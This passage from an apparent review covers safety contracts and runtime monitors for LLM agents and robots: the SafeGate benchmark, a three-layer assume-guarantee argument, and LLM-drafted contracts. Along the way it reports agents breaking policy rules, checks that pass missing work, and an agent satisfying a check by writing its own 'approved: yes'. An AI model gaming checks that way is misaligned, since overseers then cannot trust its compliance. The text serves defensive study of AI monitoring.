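A single rule causes the zeros for Claude 3.7. All three policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did both in 97 to 99% of its otherwise successful conversations. Without that rule, its second numbers rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. Breaking this rule probably harms nobody. A more worrying result is that in 46% of its successful telecom conversations, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. Engineers who score agents this way should report each rule separately or weight the rules by the harm a violation could do.

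### Robots that take spoken or written commands

A language model can also turn a command such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" into a plan for a robot. In April 2026, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, proposed a system called SafeGate that checks the command before planning begins. A language model lists the possible hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person, and a fixed set of rules then makes the decision. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. If important information is missing, such as the daughter's age, it asks. Otherwise it authorizes the command and produces a task safety contract with three parts:

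- invariants, which must hold in every state;
- guards, which must hold before a particular action;
- abort conditions, which stop the robot when they become true.

A program first checks the whole plan against this contract. During execution, the monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Any violation permanently halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action. ContrAgent can let an agent try again because the forbidden call never ran, but a robot that violates an invariant has already moved. A permanent halt is still a crude response, since the robot could stop in a doorway while holding hot coffee.

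The contract has no separate assumption, so the monitor records the same kind of violation whether a child runs up to the robot or the robot drives up to the child. The monitor checks only before and after actions, so it could also miss a child who comes close and leaves during one long movement.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision on a benchmark of 230 commands, of which 83 were safe and 100 were unsafe. The other 47 were ambiguous, and the right response to them was to ask for more information.

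| Method | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check commands or plans against logical constraints. SafeGate clearly does best at separating safe commands from unsafe ones. It made no errors in 100 commands, although its true error rate could still be about 3%. However, it failed to ask for clarification on more than 70% of ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues describe this behaviour as selective and acknowledge that it needs further work. The gap is serious because a robot may wrongly guess what is in an unlabelled bottle.

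SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulation, while RoboGuard authorized 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. None of these numbers measures the contracts at run time. Obi and colleagues tried the runtime monitor on a real robot but report only that it was useful.

### The case for three layers

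In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argued that no single check can make an agent safe. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents before 15:00 and bring them water if they need it. The argument has three premises:

1. The system must check a plan against the user's intent and the rules before it acts and before it observes the surroundings, because physical actions are often irreversible. A plan to enter a room during a rest period should fail this check.
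2. Whether the robot is certified for its present surroundings depends on sensor readings, which it gets only at execution time. One of the rooms may be closed for a medical procedure.
3. Whether a movement is safe depends on the actual path and forces, which exist only while the robot moves. A resident may step into the corridor.

They conclude that a safe system needs at least three separately certified layers. A system with fewer either omits one of the checks or performs all three inside one component, where nobody can audit them separately.

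The conclusion is partly true by definition. If one program performed all three checks at the right times, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three hidden layers, so it could not be a counterexample. Their argument for separate audits is stronger, because an auditor who finds a fault in the speed limits should not have to recheck the rules about rest periods.

The premises also suit robots better than software agents. An agent often cannot know whether a refund is permitted until it has read the order, so a check before any observation would come too early. ContrAgent instead checks each call using the results available by then. A refund agent also has no continuous movement, so the third layer is of little use. Other agents raise a problem that the three layers do not cover: several messages, each harmless and even true, can together lead an agent to a false belief. Bensalem and colleagues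 leave this for later work and suggest another layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person.

Each layer has a probabilistic contract whose guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. With illustrative values, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one task in seven would violate at least one guarantee. If an engineer knows only the separate probabilities, for example 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the probability that all three hold is at least their sum minus 2, or 0.77.

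Bensalem and colleagues also present a formula as a tighter minimum, but it actually gives a maximum. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together but leaves out the last step of the exact calculation, which is to subtract the probability that all three layers fail. In their own example, the "minimum" is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826. An engineer who used the formula as a minimum would therefore overstate the system's safety. The exact value also conflicts with 0.857, which should be the same quantity. With their figure of 0.02 for the probability that any given pair of layers fails together, no value above 0.83 is possible.

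Real values for these probabilities would be hard to obtain. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly. Several layers may also use the same language model, which can make them fail together. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that engineers must estimate the probabilities again whenever they replace the model.

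### Contracts drafted by a language model

A company with hundreds of policy rules will want a language model to write the formulas. In ContrAgent, the model first turns each rule into a formula with placeholders. An ordinary program replaces the placeholders with predicates, and the system translates the result back into English for a person to review. For all four benchmarks, a language model drafted the contracts and people inspected them. The paper does not measure how many drafts were wrong or how many errors the reviewers missed, so its results apply only to the reviewed contracts.

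The English version may protect less than it seems to, since Siu and colleagues found that English translations did not significantly improve people's judgements about specifications. SafeGate gives the model less freedom, because people write the safety conditions as templates and the model's hazard analysis determines which ones apply. A wrong analysis can still select the wrong template, but the model cannot invent a faulty formula.

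A drafted contract can look correct but be useless. Suppose a rule limits calls to a tool named "refund", but the tool's real name is "issue_refund". The predicate is never true, so every trace satisfies the contract. This contract would pass ContrAgent's automatic checks, which establish that some agent can satisfy each contract, that some environment meets its assumption and that the contracts do not conflict.

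Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own collection of checks on agents' finished work and found 47 that accepted work even when the thing they were meant to check was missing. All 47 had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in the formats of its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

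After repairs, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tried new kinds of damage on the same checks, the rate of wrong acceptances rose to 23.3%. The 209 examples had guided the repairs, so they could no longer show how the checks would handle anything else. Someone other than a contract's author should therefore write the traces that the contract must reject, and withhold some until the contract is finished.

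Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe checks that rely on answers from the party being checked. For example, a drafted contract might require every refund call to include "approved: yes". The agent writes that argument itself, so it can satisfy the rule without any approval. The predicate should instead read the approval tool's result.

Using the same model to run the agent and write the contract also risks putting the same error in both. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and the model interprets this as 30 days from the order, the agent will refuse valid requests and the contract will forbid the correct refunds. The monitor will not raise an alarm, because the refusals comply with the contract. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, stronger enforcement cannot correct a mistaken contract.
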